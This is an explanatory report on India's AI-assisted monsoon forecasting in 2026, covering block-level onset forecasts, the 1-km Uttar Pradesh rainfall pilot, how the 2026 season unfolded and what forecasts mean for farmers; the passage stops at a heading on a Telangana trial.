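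The 2025 system's scores don't measure its accuracy for individual blocks. Aitken and colleagues averaged the rainfall over each grid box before working out when onset occurred. If half of a box received 80 mm in five days and the other half received nothing, the average of 40 mm could count as the start of an onset for the whole box. The scores would probably be lower for single blocks. Aitken and colleagues mention a finer grid as a possible future improvement.

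A simple formula shows how differences within a box limit accuracy. If they are unrelated to the error in the box's forecast, then:

(block error)² = (box error)² + (spread between blocks)²

The box error, the spread and the block error are all standard deviations in days. With a box error of four days and a spread of three, the block error is five days. With a spread of six, it is just over seven. Even a perfect forecast for the box would leave a block error equal to the spread. Forecasters can use local history to correct for the part of the spread that repeats every year. The rest depends on the paths of individual storms, which they cannot predict weeks ahead.

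### What "around four days" could mean

By an error margin of around four days, Singh, the earth sciences minister, could have meant the average error, the standard deviation or an outer limit that errors rarely exceed. The difference is large, as the table shows for errors that follow a bell curve centred on zero:

| Meaning of "four days" | Onsets within four days of the forecast | Onsets more than a week from the forecast |
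|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 58% | 16% |
| Standard deviation | 68% | 8% |
| Outer limit for 95% of cases | 95% | Less than 0.1% |

The percentages differ because the mean error of a bell curve is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so a mean error of four days implies a standard deviation of about five days. With 3,196 blocks, an average year would have about 1,360 onsets outside the four-day margin if Singh meant the mean error, about 1,010 if he meant the standard deviation, and about 160 if he meant the outer limit. The number could vary greatly from year to year because neighbouring blocks tend to be early or late together.

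He probably didn't mean an outer limit. An outer limit would imply a mean error of only 1.6 days, smaller than AIFS and NeuralGCM achieved in 2025 for areas about 400 times the size of a block, even at lead times of 15 days or less. Even a forecast that always named the right week would have a mean error of about 1.7 days, measured from the middle of that week.

If four days is the mean error, the forecast may not be much better in some places than always predicting the normal onset date. The IMD's declared dates have a standard deviation of five to eight days over most of India, so predicting the normal date every year would give a mean error of about four to six and a half days. Onset in a single block probably varies more, so four days could still be a real improvement there, but Singh gave no baseline.

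#### One figure for every lead time

The error differs between forecasts made one week and four weeks ahead, as the 2025 scores of AIFS and NeuralGCM showed. A week before onset, the weather that will bring the rain may already be developing, but a forecast made four weeks before relies mostly on past onset dates. When Masiwal and colleagues scored each five-day period separately, they accepted errors of up to two days for onsets one to five days ahead and up to five days for those nearly a month ahead.

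Singh's figure may be an average over all lead times. The two models' errors at short and long range in 2025 average 4.1 days, although the match could be a coincidence. Such an average would understate the forecast's accuracy one week ahead and overstate it four weeks ahead.

A mean error can also leave out the worst failures. Masiwal and colleagues calculated it only from forecasts that predicted an onset within the period, so misses did not affect it. A model that seldom predicted an onset could therefore have a small mean error and still be of little use to farmers.

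Accuracy also varies by region. Compared with climatology, the ensembles' probabilities were less skilful north and east of the core monsoon zone than inside it, although their predicted dates did better there. The IMD's forecast extends north to Punjab and east to West Bengal, so errors in some regions could differ greatly from a single figure for the whole area.

### Why the IMD forecasts by block

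The IMD justifies the block forecasts mainly by how people would use them. At the launch, officials said that local forecasts would help with farm planning, water management and disaster preparedness, according to Informist. The agriculture ministry plans to distribute them partly through Agri Stack, the government's digital system for farm records, Rediff reported. If those records include a farmer's block, the ministry can easily match each farmer to a forecast, which would be useful even if 100 blocks had the same probabilities. But a farmer who sees a forecast for their own block may assume it is based on detailed local information, and so sow too early or wait for rain that has already started.

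The IMD started with an area that depends heavily on rain, and Goemkarponn's *IMD launches AI powered monsoon forecast system for 16 states* reports encouraging test results there. Forecasting for every block would require a denser observing network than many states have, according to a digest of The Hindu's report on the launch.

Karnataka shows that counting stations is not enough. The state has nearly as many gauges on paper as the IMD's district monitoring network had in 2025, and much of its farmland is rain-fed, yet it is not in the first phase. If more than half of those gauges are broken, repairing them may matter more than installing new ones.

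### How to test the block forecasts

A fair test needs a public record of every forecast, published before the outcome is known. The Chicago team uploaded its forecasts to a public archive nine times during the 2025 season. The IMD could also upload its probabilities for all 3,196 blocks to a public archive every Wednesday, along with the version of the model that produced them.

The IMD would also have to settle its definition of onset before the season, including the rainfall thresholds and the length of dry spell that rules out an onset. The Northern Limit of Monsoon would be a poor standard for checking the forecasts, because IMD forecasters draw it partly by judgement and would in effect be assessing their own work. It can also lag behind local rainfall, as it did in several of the 2025 system's boxes.

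Researchers should take the actual onset dates from rain gauges inside each block. If gaps in a block's record make the date uncertain, they should leave out that block and publish a list of those omitted. They should score each of the four weeks separately with the probability scores used in 2025, and report misses and false alarms alongside the mean error.

The forecasts should have to beat both climatology and the evolving-expectations model, calculated for each block where the records allow. A third baseline, the average forecast for the surrounding box copied to every block in it, would test whether the block-level detail is useful. Researchers could also take pairs of blocks in the same box and count how often the block with the earlier predicted onset gets its rains first. If this happens only about half the time, the forecasts are no better than chance at predicting which block's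 rains will come first.

One season would not be a large enough test, even with 3,196 blocks, because together the blocks cover about the same area as 32 of the 2025 system's boxes, and neighbouring blocks share much of their weather. The IMD could add hindcasts for earlier years, using the same version of the model and leaving each test year out of the data used for the local corrections. That part of the test could include only blocks with long gauge records.

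## How does the 1-km rainfall forecast for Uttar Pradesh work?

The IMD's pilot for Uttar Pradesh forecasts hourly rainfall for the next ten days on a grid of squares one kilometre wide. It probably starts from Mithuna, a physics-based global model with grid squares about 12 km wide, and uses AI to estimate how the rain varies inside each square. This adds detail but does little to correct errors in the location of a storm in Mithuna's forecast.

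The pilot and the IMD's block forecasts of monsoon onset help with different decisions. Hourly rainfall forecasts are less useful for choosing a sowing date than for deciding when to irrigate, spray a crop or clear a drain.

Uttar Pradesh covers about 241,000 square kilometres, so a ten-day forecast at 1-km resolution contains about 58 million values. Mithuna divides the same area into about 1,700 squares and produces only 400,000 values over ten days, so the AI has to supply the rest.

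### The coarse forecast behind the pilot

Rediff credits the pilot to the NCMRWF, the forecasting centre in Noida. The evidence that the pilot uses Mithuna is second-hand, from SuperKalam's digest of The Hindu's report, which gives Mithuna's grid spacing as 12.5 km.

A written answer to parliament from before the launch makes this more likely. The Ministry of Earth Sciences' *Advanced Computer Simulation Models to Improve Localised Weather Forecasting* (2025) does not mention the pilot, but it describes using AI to refine Mithuna's output to "hyperlocal scales". Mithuna simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land surface and sea ice together. It runs on Arunika, the supercomputer that the NCMRWF also uses for its experiments with AI weather models.

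Mithuna is the best-supported candidate for the model whose forecast is refined to 1 km, because the ministry links the AI refinement to it. The government's Bharat Forecast System could also have supplied the forecast, since it has a finer grid, at 6 km, and also predicts rain up to ten days ahead. The AI weather models that the NCMRWF runs, including GraphCast, are less likely because their grid is about 25 km.

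Mithuna also includes a 4-km regional model for the Indian subcontinent, and the ministry mentions in its answer that it is refining that model's output too. If the pilot uses the regional model for the first few days, those forecasts could be noticeably better. A thunderstorm may be only 10 km across and fit inside one of the global model's squares. The global model cannot simulate such a storm directly, so it estimates the combined effect of the storm clouds in each square. A 4-km grid is fine enough to simulate some of the larger storms.

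The AI method is probably a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of model that produces realistic-looking images or maps. In its answer, the ministry names GANs as a way to refine Mithuna's forecasts and reports a successful test of meteoGAN, the 300-metre rainfall model, in and around Delhi. The test used ground measurements and CHIRPS, a rainfall dataset that combines satellite and gauge data. CHIRPS has a grid of about 5 km, so only the ground measurements could show whether the 300-metre detail was right.

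Rediff reports that the IMD's new systems draw on satellites, Doppler radar, rain gauges and numerical models, but does not explain at what stage each is used. Mithuna uses radar, satellite and weather station data to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, so some of these inputs may reach the pilot only through Mithuna. The NCMRWF could also have used radar and gauge data to train the AI or to check its forecasts.

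### Training a network to add detail

Forecasters could in principle run a physics-based model on a 1-km grid. But a grid 12 times finer has 144 times as many squares, and the model needs time steps about 12 times shorter to remain stable. The same forecast would therefore take roughly 1,700 times as much computing. AI downscaling avoids most of this cost by learning from past examples what the fine detail usually looks like:

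1. **Pair the maps.** Developers match coarse rainfall maps from the past with detailed maps of the rain that fell in the same hours. They often add the height of the land, and winds and humidity from the coarse model.
2. **Train the network.** As with an AI weather model, a computer adjusts the network over many thousands of examples. Here the network learns to turn each coarse map into a fine one, with 144 values for every 12-km square.
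3. **Test it.** Developers run the network on a season that they left out of the training and compare its maps with the observations.
4. **Apply it.** When a new ten-day forecast arrives, the network converts each of its 240 hourly maps.

The first step largely determines what the network can learn. If developers pair real forecasts with observed rain, the network can learn to correct regular errors, such as too much drizzle. But forecasts often put storms in the wrong place. When the coarse map shows a storm 30 km west of the real one, adding detail cannot make the two match, so the network tends to spread light rain over a wide area.

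Developers can avoid this by averaging a detailed map of observed rain into 12-km squares and training the network to recover the original. The maps then line up exactly, and the network learns realistic detail. But the training data doesn't include Mithuna's errors, so the network can't learn to correct them. A compromise is to train on forecasts made only a few hours ahead, when most predicted storms are still close to their actual positions.

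Researchers have tried similar methods on Indian rainfall. In *Downscaling and reconstruction of high-resolution gridded rainfall data over India*, Murukesh, Golla and Kumar (2023) used a GAN, treating the task like sharpening a low-resolution photograph. Such studies can show whether a network restores realistic detail to a rainfall record, but they are weaker evidence for the pilot because a forecast made a week ahead has errors that a rainfall record does not.

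Detailed rainfall maps for training the model are also hard to find. In Uttar Pradesh, one box of the IMD's quarter-degree rainfall record covers nearly 700 of the pilot's squares, and the record gives daily totals rather than hourly ones. Radar can map rain at about the right scale, but it infers the amount from the echoes of raindrops, and those estimates need to be corrected with gauges. Automatic gauges measure hourly rain well, but only at single points.

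### One blurred map or several sharp ones

Even with perfect training data, a coarse map does not contain enough information to determine the fine one. If Mithuna forecasts an average of 5 mm of rain in one hour over a 12-km square, that could mean steady rain everywhere, which is unlikely to flood streets. It could also mean a narrow storm that is likely to flood streets because it drops 60 mm on a strip 1 km wide and leaves the rest of the square dry.

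Now suppose a storm is certain and could equally well hit any of the 12 strips. A network can forecast 5 mm everywhere or pick a strip and forecast 60 mm there:

| Forecast | Expected mean squared error | Forecasts heavy rain? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm in every strip | 275 | No |
| 60 mm in one strip picked at random, none elsewhere | 550 | Yes, but in the right strip only one time in 12 |

Training to minimise squared error therefore favours the smoother forecast, as it does in AI weather models, even though 5 mm everywhere cannot happen. *Comprehensive inter-comparison of generative AI models for super-resolution precipitation downscaling* (Singh, Papalexiou and colleagues, 2026) describes overly smooth rainfall as a common fault of networks that produce a single best map.

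The same arithmetic makes the Ministry of Earth Sciences' claims about accuracy hard to judge. In its answer to parliament, the ministry credits AI techniques with smaller root-mean-square errors and with improvements of "up to 20-30%" in medium-range skill for rainfall totals. In the example, blurring alone reduces the root-mean-square error (the square root of the mean squared error) by 29 per cent while removing all the heavy rain. The ministry gives no test period, lead time or results for heavy rain that would rule out blurring as the explanation.

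A GAN avoids the blur by training two networks together. The generator takes the coarse map and a set of random numbers and produces a fine map. The discriminator receives real and generated maps and estimates how likely each is to be real. Developers adjust the generator until the discriminator can no longer reliably tell them apart. A map showing a uniform 5 mm would fail because rain from real storms varies from place to place.

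Different random numbers should give different maps, all consistent with the same coarse forecast. If a network made 60 maps of the storm in the example, about five would put the storm in any given strip. A forecaster could then report the chance of heavy rain that the coarse forecast implies for each strip, roughly 8 per cent.

Another approach predicts a range of possible amounts for each square and their probabilities. Forecasters can then make a map by drawing a random amount for each square. Because each amount is drawn separately, a downpour may appear next to a dry square by chance rather than as part of a storm. González-Abad (2024), in *A Likelihood-Based Generative Approach for Spatially Consistent Precipitation Downscaling*, proposed combining this method with GAN training so that the amounts are realistic and consistent between neighbouring squares.

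One weakness of GANs is that, during training, the generator can stop using the random numbers and produce almost the same map every time. Some GANs for sharpening images have no random input and produce a single crisp map, which looks more trustworthy than a blurred one but may show the storm in the wrong strip.

The IMD has not said whether the pilot produces one rainfall map for each forecast or many possible ones. This matters to users at least as much as the 1-km resolution. A single map might show a farmer 60 mm over one village and nothing over the next, when many maps could show that both villages have a small chance of a downpour.

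### When the storm is in the wrong place

In the example, Mithuna placed the storm in the right 12-km square, but it will often place a storm in the wrong one. Suppose the pilot forecasts heavy rain over an area of 5 km by 5 km, and a storm of that size arrives at the right hour but 10 km further west. If each 1-km square is checked separately, the forecast has 25 misses, 25 false alarms and no correct squares of heavy rain. A forecast of no heavy rain would have only the 25 misses, so it would score better despite being less useful.

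Forecasters deal with this by scoring neighbourhoods instead of single squares. The fractions skill score, a standard measure of this kind, compares the share of squares with heavy rain around each point:

score = 1 − [sum of (F − O)²] ÷ [sum of F² + sum of O²]

F is the share of squares in the neighbourhood where the forecast has heavy rain, and O is the share where heavy rain fell. The sums run over all points on the map. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no overlap. For the storm forecast 10 km out of place, the score depends on the width of the neighbourhood:

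| Width of neighbourhood | Fractions skill score |
|---|---|
| 1 km | 0 |
| 5 km | 0 |
| 11 km | 0.15 |
| 21 km | 0.57 |
| 41 km | 0.79 |

For small storms, forecasters usually treat a score of about 0.5 as the minimum for a useful forecast. This forecast reaches that score when the neighbourhood is about 19 km wide, nearly twice the error in the storm's position. So although the map has 1-km squares, its useful resolution in this case is about the size of an average Indian block. A farmer could reasonably take it as a warning of heavy rain somewhere nearby, but not as a prediction that rain will fall on one field and not the next.

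Timing errors have a similar effect. If a band of rain moving at 30 km an hour arrives two hours later than forecast, the hourly map misplaces it by 60 km, though the day's total may still be accurate. Hourly forecasts are therefore harder to get right than daily ones, even when both come from the same underlying weather forecast.

Both kinds of error grow with lead time. If the typical error in a storm's position reached 50 km, the neighbourhood would have to be about 100 km wide for the score to reach 0.5. The low-pressure system that brings rain on the tenth day may not exist when the forecast begins, and no downscaling method can predict which village will get that rain.

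A generative model can hide this decline because it adds the same realistic fine detail to every coarse map, so the map for day ten can look as sharp as the map for tomorrow. Forecasters could show the decline by publishing probabilities, or by switching to larger areas and daily totals after the first few days.

Fine detail in rainfall is more predictable where mountains control the rain, as in the Western Ghats on India's west coast. Most of Uttar Pradesh lies on the flat Ganges plain, where a storm's position depends much more on chance. The main exceptions are the foothills along the northern border and the hillier country in the south. Rain in Uttar Pradesh is therefore difficult to forecast to the nearest kilometre, and the IMD chose the state for other reasons.

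### Why the IMD chose Uttar Pradesh

The IMD chose Uttar Pradesh for its dense observing network, but the state's need for better weather services was probably a factor too. According to News On AIR (2026), the news service of India's public radio, earth sciences minister Jitendra Singh called the state one of the most important regions for advanced weather services because of its exposure to floods, droughts, heatwaves and thunderstorms.

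Published counts of the state's instruments differ greatly, apparently because they describe two separate networks. The India Meteorological Department's *Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) gives the smaller numbers, which seem to cover only the department's own equipment. The larger numbers come from Yogi Adityanath, the state's chief minister, as reported in Prokerala's *Regional Meteorological Centre will scientifically advance the vision of Viksit Bharat* (June 2026). The radar figures for the state government come from Prokerala's *Doppler Radars to provide advance warnings of storms and extremely heavy rainfall*, published in October.

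| | IMD, June 2026 | State government, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic weather stations | 107 | 450 |
| Automatic rain gauges | 140 | 2,000 |
| Doppler radars | 3 in operation | 2 installed out of 5 planned |

Some of the radars in the state's plan may also be in the IMD's count, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

Most of the weather stations and rain gauges in Uttar Pradesh belong to the state's network. The IMD has one for every 975 square kilometres, while the state has one for every 98. That makes the state's network more than three times as dense as the one the IMD planned for the whole country in 2026. The state's instruments are also automatic. Observers usually read manual gauges only once a day, which is too infrequent to check an hourly forecast.

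Still, the number of working instruments may be lower. According to Drishti IAS's *450 Automatic Weather Stations will be Built in Uttar Pradesh* (2023), the state's relief department ordered 450 stations and 2,000 gauges in October 2023. The chief minister gave the same figures, so he may have been quoting the number bought rather than the number sending data.

Even if every instrument works, the two networks together have a gauge in only about one in 90 of the pilot's squares, so forecasts for the rest can't be checked directly. Gauges about 10 km apart can show that a forecast misplaced a storm by 20 km, but a storm 5 km wide could pass between them unrecorded.

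The state's records are also short. The relief department wanted the stations ready for the 2024 monsoon, so by the launch they could have recorded two monsoon seasons at most, or about 5,900 hours. Many of those hours were dry, and one storm can account for several of the wet ones. Very heavy rain is rarer, so a model trained only on these data would have few examples of the events that matter most. The NCMRWF may have added older satellite or radar data, which cover more years but measure rain less directly.

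Radar could fill many of the gaps between gauges. The state government says each of its radars has a range of about 250 to 500 km, but rainfall estimates are best at much shorter distances. A radar beam tilted upwards by half a degree is about 1.5 km above the ground at a distance of 100 km and nearly 6 km above it at 250 km, where it can miss what happens in the lower part of a cloud. Three radars cover at most 40 per cent of Uttar Pradesh within 100 km. The state has installed radars in the east, at Azamgarh and Varanasi, and is working on others in Lucknow, Jhansi and Aligarh, which would improve coverage of the centre, south and west.

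### The pilot since May 2026

As of early December 2026, neither the IMD nor the NCMRWF appears to have published accuracy scores for the pilot. The most useful comparison would be with Mithuna's 12-km forecasts, because the pilot has to improve on them to justify the extra detail. Researchers could withhold some rain gauges from training and score both forecasts at those sites, separately for each day of lead time and for heavy rain. The daily scores would show forecasters how many of the ten days to publish at full detail.

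The benefit of better forecasts also depends on people acting on them. Storms on 13 May, the day after the launch, killed people in several districts of Uttar Pradesh. Adityanath said a review found that the state's early warning system had worked but local officials had not responded. When another storm threatened a few days later, he said, alerts reached people's phones three hours ahead. If this account of his own government's work is right, the main problem on 13 May was the local response, which a finer rainfall map would not have fixed.

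The pilot's forecast stops at the state border, which could limit its use for floods. Adityanath also described how authorities cleared worshippers from a temple near Saharanpur, in the foothills, after a timely warning from the IMD. He said floods there often follow heavy rain in the hills and around Dehradun, in neighbouring Uttarakhand.

The IMD does not appear to have extended the pilot to another state. Officials said at the launch that they expected to do so if states installed more observing equipment, according to Informist. Expansion therefore depends partly on state budgets. Uttar Pradesh expects to spend 224.5 million rupees on its five radars, including building work at the sites, and must also maintain them and about 2,450 stations and gauges. It ordered those stations and gauges 31 months before the pilot began, so a state with a sparse network could wait several years for a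 similar forecast.

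## What happened in the 2026 monsoon?

The 2026 monsoon reached Kerala nine days later than the IMD had forecast and barely advanced in the third week of June, but it covered the whole country within a day of the normal date. By the end of September, India had received 12.6 per cent less rain than average. It was a difficult first season for the AI block forecasts, but nobody appears to have published an assessment of them.

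### The missed date in Kerala

On 15 May, three days after the launch, the IMD forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala on 26 May, give or take four days. The next day the monsoon arrived over the south Andaman Sea and the Nicobar Islands, nearly six days early, according to Vikaspedia's *Southwest monsoon*, a government web page that reproduces the IMD's summary of the season. But the monsoon did not reach Kerala on 26 May, and the IMD moved its forecast to 2–4 June, Business Today (2026) reported. The IMD declared the onset on 4 June, five days after the original margin ended. The onset had last fallen outside the forecast margin in 2015.

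The 26 May date came from a statistical model that the IMD has used for Kerala since 2005, not from the new AI system. The model is an equation fitted to past onset dates. Its six predictors include minimum temperatures in northwest India and the timing of the pre-monsoon rainfall peak over the southern peninsula. It produces one onset date a year, for Kerala only.

Its forecasts have been within four days of the actual onset in 20 of 22 seasons. The onset date over Kerala has a standard deviation of about seven days, so predicting 1 June every year would be accurate to within four days less than half the time. In 2026, though, that prediction would have been only three days off.

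Outlook Business quoted Singh giving a similar figure, around four days, for the block forecasts. Errors in the Kerala forecasts have rarely exceeded four days, but this is unlikely to hold for single blocks.

The AI forecasts do not cover Kerala, so the Kerala miss is not direct evidence of their accuracy. It could have affected them indirectly if the IMD kept the 2025 system's rule that a local onset counts only after the Kerala declaration. Under that rule, forecasters working in May had to assume a date for Kerala, and assuming 26 May would have made onset in the earliest weeks look too likely. The effect was probably small, because most of the covered blocks normally get the monsoon well after the first week of June.

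Published explanations for the delay give little detail. Business Today reported that atmospheric conditions had supported the early date when the India Meteorological Department (IMD) made its forecast, which suggests that they changed afterwards. In its declaration, the IMD described an increase in cloud over the southeast Arabian Sea during the previous two days, so this was probably among the last conditions to be met. The IMD's summary of the season records the error without explaining it.

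El Niño may have contributed to the miss. It developed during May, after the IMD had taken some of the measurements behind its forecast. The other miss, in 2015, also came in a strong El Niño year with a late monsoon, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

### A week with little progress

After Kerala, the monsoon at first moved quickly. By 8 June it had advanced into more parts of Maharashtra, according to ICAR-CRIDA's *Progress of rainfall as on 08 Jun 2026* (2026). ICAR-CRIDA is a government institute in Hyderabad that studies rain-fed farming, and its bulletins are the best available record of the advance through June. They show how much of the AI forecast area the monsoon had reached:

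| Date | Parts of the AI forecast area reached |
|---|---|
| 14 June | West Bengal, southern Maharashtra, southern Telangana, parts of Bihar and Jharkhand |
| 21 June | The same areas and part of Odisha |
| 23 June | All of West Bengal, Telangana and Odisha, parts of Maharashtra, Chhattisgarh, Jharkhand and Bihar |
| 9 July | The whole area |

A farmer in Nagpur, in the Vidarbha region of eastern Maharashtra, would have expected the monsoon on 18 June by counting forward from the Kerala onset, three days after the normal date. But on 22 June ICAR-CRIDA was still advising farmers in Vidarbha to delay sowing until enough monsoon rain arrived. Rainfall there since 1 June was 80 per cent below normal. This was the second year in a row that counting from the Kerala onset gave a misleading date for the area near Nagpur.

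By 21 June, ten days after the monsoon normally reaches Mumbai, the surrounding Konkan coast had received 86 per cent less rain than normal for the month so far. The monsoon had not yet reached Madhya Pradesh, and forecasters expected heatwaves in the east of the state.

The monsoon resumed its advance on 22 June, when it entered northern Telangana and most of Odisha and Jharkhand, according to ICAR-CRIDA's *Progress of rainfall as on 22 Jun 2026* (2026). A day later, it had still not reached nine of the 16 states and territories in the AI forecast area: Madhya Pradesh, Gujarat, Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan, Punjab, Haryana, Himachal Pradesh, Uttarakhand and Delhi. It covered all nine in the next 16 days and completed its advance on 9 July, one day after the normal date, so the delay had largely disappeared by the time it reached the far northwest. Published reports do not give enough dates to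 show how late the monsoon was in each of the nine.

Telangana shows why a forecast for each block could be useful. The monsoon had reached the south of the state by 14 June but did not enter the north until 22 June. A good block forecast in early June would have shown that difference.

### How the conventional forecast did

The IMD's weekly block forecasts for June do not appear to be publicly available. Its conventional extended-range forecasts are, and one of them started from conditions on 10 June, a Wednesday, the day on which the department also issues its block forecasts. ICAR-CRIDA's *National Agromet Advisory Services Bulletin* (2026) gives its predictions for the week of 12–18 June, which the table compares with rainfall since the start of the month:

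| Region | Forecast for 12–18 June | Rainfall compared with normal, 1–14 June | Rainfall compared with normal, 1–21 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marathwada (Maharashtra) | Above normal | −51% | −69% |
| Vidarbha (Maharashtra) | Normal | −68% | −80% |
| Chhattisgarh | Normal | −53% | −67% |
| Eastern Madhya Pradesh | Below normal | −48% | −69% |
| Konkan (Maharashtra) | Far below normal | −73% | −86% |

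The forecast was right about the Konkan coast and eastern Madhya Pradesh but wrong about the other three regions, where rainfall was below normal in the week of 11–17 June. The shortfalls grew between 14 and 21 June. Vidarbha's total went from 68 to 80 per cent below normal, so its rainfall in that week must have been more than 80 per cent below normal.

On 10 June the extended-range system predicted above-normal rain for Konkan and Marathwada in the week of 19–25 June. A week later, it predicted a large shortfall in both regions for the same dates. A farmer in Marathwada who had prepared to sow based on the first forecast would have learned of the change only two days before that week began.

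These errors matter for the block forecasts because, according to reports from the launch, those forecasts are partly based on extended-range prediction systems. If they relied heavily on these systems, they probably showed the monsoon arriving too early in Marathwada and Chhattisgarh. But the AI models could have corrected the error, since AIFS and NeuralGCM both predicted the 2025 dry spell in hindcasts. The block forecasts of 10 June would show which happened in 2026, so they are the ones most worth publishing.

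### Rain before the monsoon and a dry week after it

Some places had plenty of rain before the monsoon arrived. Rainfall in Rajasthan, Haryana and Delhi was normal or above normal in both weeks from 4 to 17 June, when the monsoon was still hundreds of kilometres away. Western Madhya Pradesh also had near-normal rain in the first two weeks of June. By 21 June the region's rainfall total was 30 per cent below normal, and the extended-range forecast was for another week far below normal.

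These areas normally get little rain in early June, so the showers may have been too light to prompt many farmers to sow. Even so, a block forecast should have given a low chance of onset there despite the rain.

Rainfall across India was 51.1 per cent below normal in the week ending 15 July, according to Hindustan Times' *Southwest monsoon ends with 12.6% deficit, fourth-lowest rainfall since 2001* (2026). The monsoon had officially covered the country only on 9 July. In some blocks, the first rains of late June or early July may therefore have been a false onset, even though the monsoon had officially arrived. *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) describes how the late monsoon and erratic June rain left farmers with small plots less time to sow.

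### El Niño and the season's rainfall

El Niño developed as the season began. In April the Pacific was still moving out of a weak La Niña, the opposite, cooler state. In August Singh told parliament that El Niño had developed during May and had a 70 to 90 per cent probability of lasting until February 2027 (Down To Earth, 2026). At the end of August the IMD said in its *Monthly Outlook for Rainfall and Temperature during September 2026* (2026) that it expected El Niño to strengthen further. Senjo (2026) reported in *El Nino may intensify as southwest monsoon ends with 12.6% deficit* that by October forecasters thought it could become the strongest since 1950.

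In some years, a positive Indian Ocean Dipole, with warm water in the west of the ocean and cool water in the east, partly offsets the effect of El Niño. In 2026 the dipole was still neutral at the end of August, so it had offset little of that effect. Mithun (2026), in *Why this El Nino has hit India's monsoon so hard*, attributes the weakest season since 2015 to a strong El Niño and a positive dipole that developed late.

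The IMD had forecast a dry season. In April it predicted 92 per cent of average rainfall, give or take 5 points, and in late May it reduced this to 90 per cent, give or take 4. At the onset, it put the chance of a deficient season at 60 per cent, according to Sangomla (2026), in *Monsoon 2026 has arrived*. The final total was 759.4 mm, or 87 per cent of average, the fourth lowest since 2001 and within the margins of both forecasts. The regional forecasts were less successful:

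| Region | Most likely rainfall, forecast on 29 May | Actual rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Northwest India | Below 92% of average | 94.1% |
| Central India | Below 94% | 97% |
| Southern peninsula | Below 94% | 76% |
| Northeast India | 94–106% | 74% |
| Core monsoon zone | Below 94% | Just below 94% |

Northwest and central India were wetter than forecast, while the northeast was much drier, so the errors partly cancelled out in the national total. East and northeast India together had their driest monsoon since 1901.

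Rainfall also varied a lot from month to month. June had 65 per cent of its average rainfall, July 101 per cent, August 84 per cent and September 92 per cent. Sharma (2026) blames a lack of weather systems in June and a long break in the rains in August in *Monsoon-2026*, a season review for the private forecaster Skymet.

A poor start did not always lead to a poor season. On 21 June Odisha's rainfall was 47 per cent below normal. By the end of September it was about 30 per cent above normal, and Odisha was the only one of India's 36 meteorological subdivisions with excess rain. An accurate onset forecast would have helped a farmer there choose a sowing date but given little indication of the season's total rainfall.

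### No published results for the AI forecasts

As of early December 2026, neither the IMD, the IITM, the two ministries, parliament nor independent researchers appear to have published an archive of the weekly block forecasts or any verification of them. The only evidence of the system's accuracy is still what officials said at the launch.

If the IMD kept to its schedule, it issued nine rounds of forecasts between 13 May and 8 July. Its onset rule requires 30 days of rainfall data after each onset, so researchers could have confirmed most onset dates by mid-August and should now be able to check the forecasts against them.

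In its summary of the season, the department reviewed its other forecasts but did not mention the AI system. It described its seasonal rainfall forecast as accurate, said its El Niño and Indian Ocean forecasts were broadly consistent with what happened, and acknowledged the Kerala error.

The results may still appear in the department's annual monsoon report, as the 2026 edition does not seem to be out yet. The 2025 edition compares forecasts with outcomes for periods ranging from the next few hours to the whole season, according to the IMD.

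The AI system also seems to have had little influence on some official advice. ICAR-CRIDA prepared its national farm bulletins jointly with the IMD, and both June editions cite the conventional extended-range forecast as their basis.

### Does El Niño make 2026 a better test?

El Niño probably made onset harder to forecast. Strong El Niños are rare, so both the historical record and the AI models' training data contain few of them. The 2025 system also had no direct information about unusual sea temperatures. If the IMD's system has the same design, it could detect El Niño only through its effects on the atmosphere at the start of each forecast.

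But El Niño does not always disrupt the monsoon. According to Prokerala's *IMD forecast of El Nino helped govt prepare for weak monsoon* (2026), Singh told parliament in August that only seven of the 16 El Niño years since 1950 had below-normal monsoon rainfall. Those figures are based on total rainfall for the season and don't show when the rains began.

El Niño could make onset easier to predict. It changes slowly, so a model that simulates the ocean can use it to predict conditions several weeks ahead. If the IMD's blend includes such a model, El Niño may have improved the forecasts three or four weeks ahead, where the AI models add least.

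The June delay makes 2026 a useful test of the forecasts, whatever caused it. When the monsoon arrives on time everywhere, a forecast based on normal dates does well, and a better system has little room to improve on it. In 2026, farmers in Vidarbha who relied on normal dates would have expected the monsoon at least a week too early. The evolving-expectations model would probably also have beaten normal dates in such a season, so it is a fairer benchmark than they are.

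Such a delay can happen without El Niño. In 2025 the monsoon's advance stalled for even longer, yet the season ended with 108 per cent of average rainfall. The advance was interrupted in similar ways in a wet season and a dry one, so scoring hindcasts of 2025 from the IMD's current system alongside its real forecasts for 2026 would help to separate the effect of El Niño from the difficulty of predicting a stalled monsoon.

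## Do farmers gain from onset forecasts?

Farmers change their plans when they receive an onset forecast they trust. In the best trial so far, in Telangana in 2022, households that received one also spent slightly more on food. But that trial used a different forecast from the ones the agriculture ministry sent out in 2025 and the IMD launched in 2026. No published study has measured whether either of those raised farmers' incomes.

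### What a forecast can change

A farmer with a few weeks' notice can change the sowing date, the crop or variety, the area planted and the spending on inputs. The non-profit Precision Development (PxD, 2025) describes a farmer in Madhya Pradesh who switched to more lucrative crops in 2025 because the forecast convinced him that the season would be long enough for them.

The onset date matters more for some crops than for others. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, compared onset dates with crop yields in Indian districts from 1997 to 2022. A monsoon that arrived three weeks late reduced rice yields by 2–3.4 per cent and cotton yields by 5.2–8.6 per cent. The losses remained when the researchers controlled for the season's total rainfall. A farmer who expects a late start therefore has a reason to plant less cotton.

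Two farmers can also be right to respond differently to the same forecast. Suppose heavy rain falls in early June, and two neighbours learn that there is a 30 per cent chance of a false onset. Each can sow now or wait two weeks. One has enough savings to sow again if the seedlings die, and the other does not. The profits below are invented for illustration:

| Profit in rupees | Farmer with savings | Farmer without savings |
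|---|---|---|
| Sows now, and the rains continue | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Sows now, and the onset is false | 20,000 | −12,000 |
| Waits | 38,000 | 38,000 |
| Average from sowing now, at a 30% risk | 41,000 | 31,400 |

The farmer with savings should sow, because 41,000 is more than 38,000. The farmer without savings should wait. Each has a break-even risk, above which waiting is better:

break-even risk = (profit if the rains continue − profit from waiting) ÷ (profit if the rains continue − profit after a false onset)

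This comes to 40 per cent for the farmer with savings and 19 per cent for the one without. The forecast of 30 per cent lies between the two, so giving both farmers the same instruction would be wrong for one of them.

### The Telangana trial

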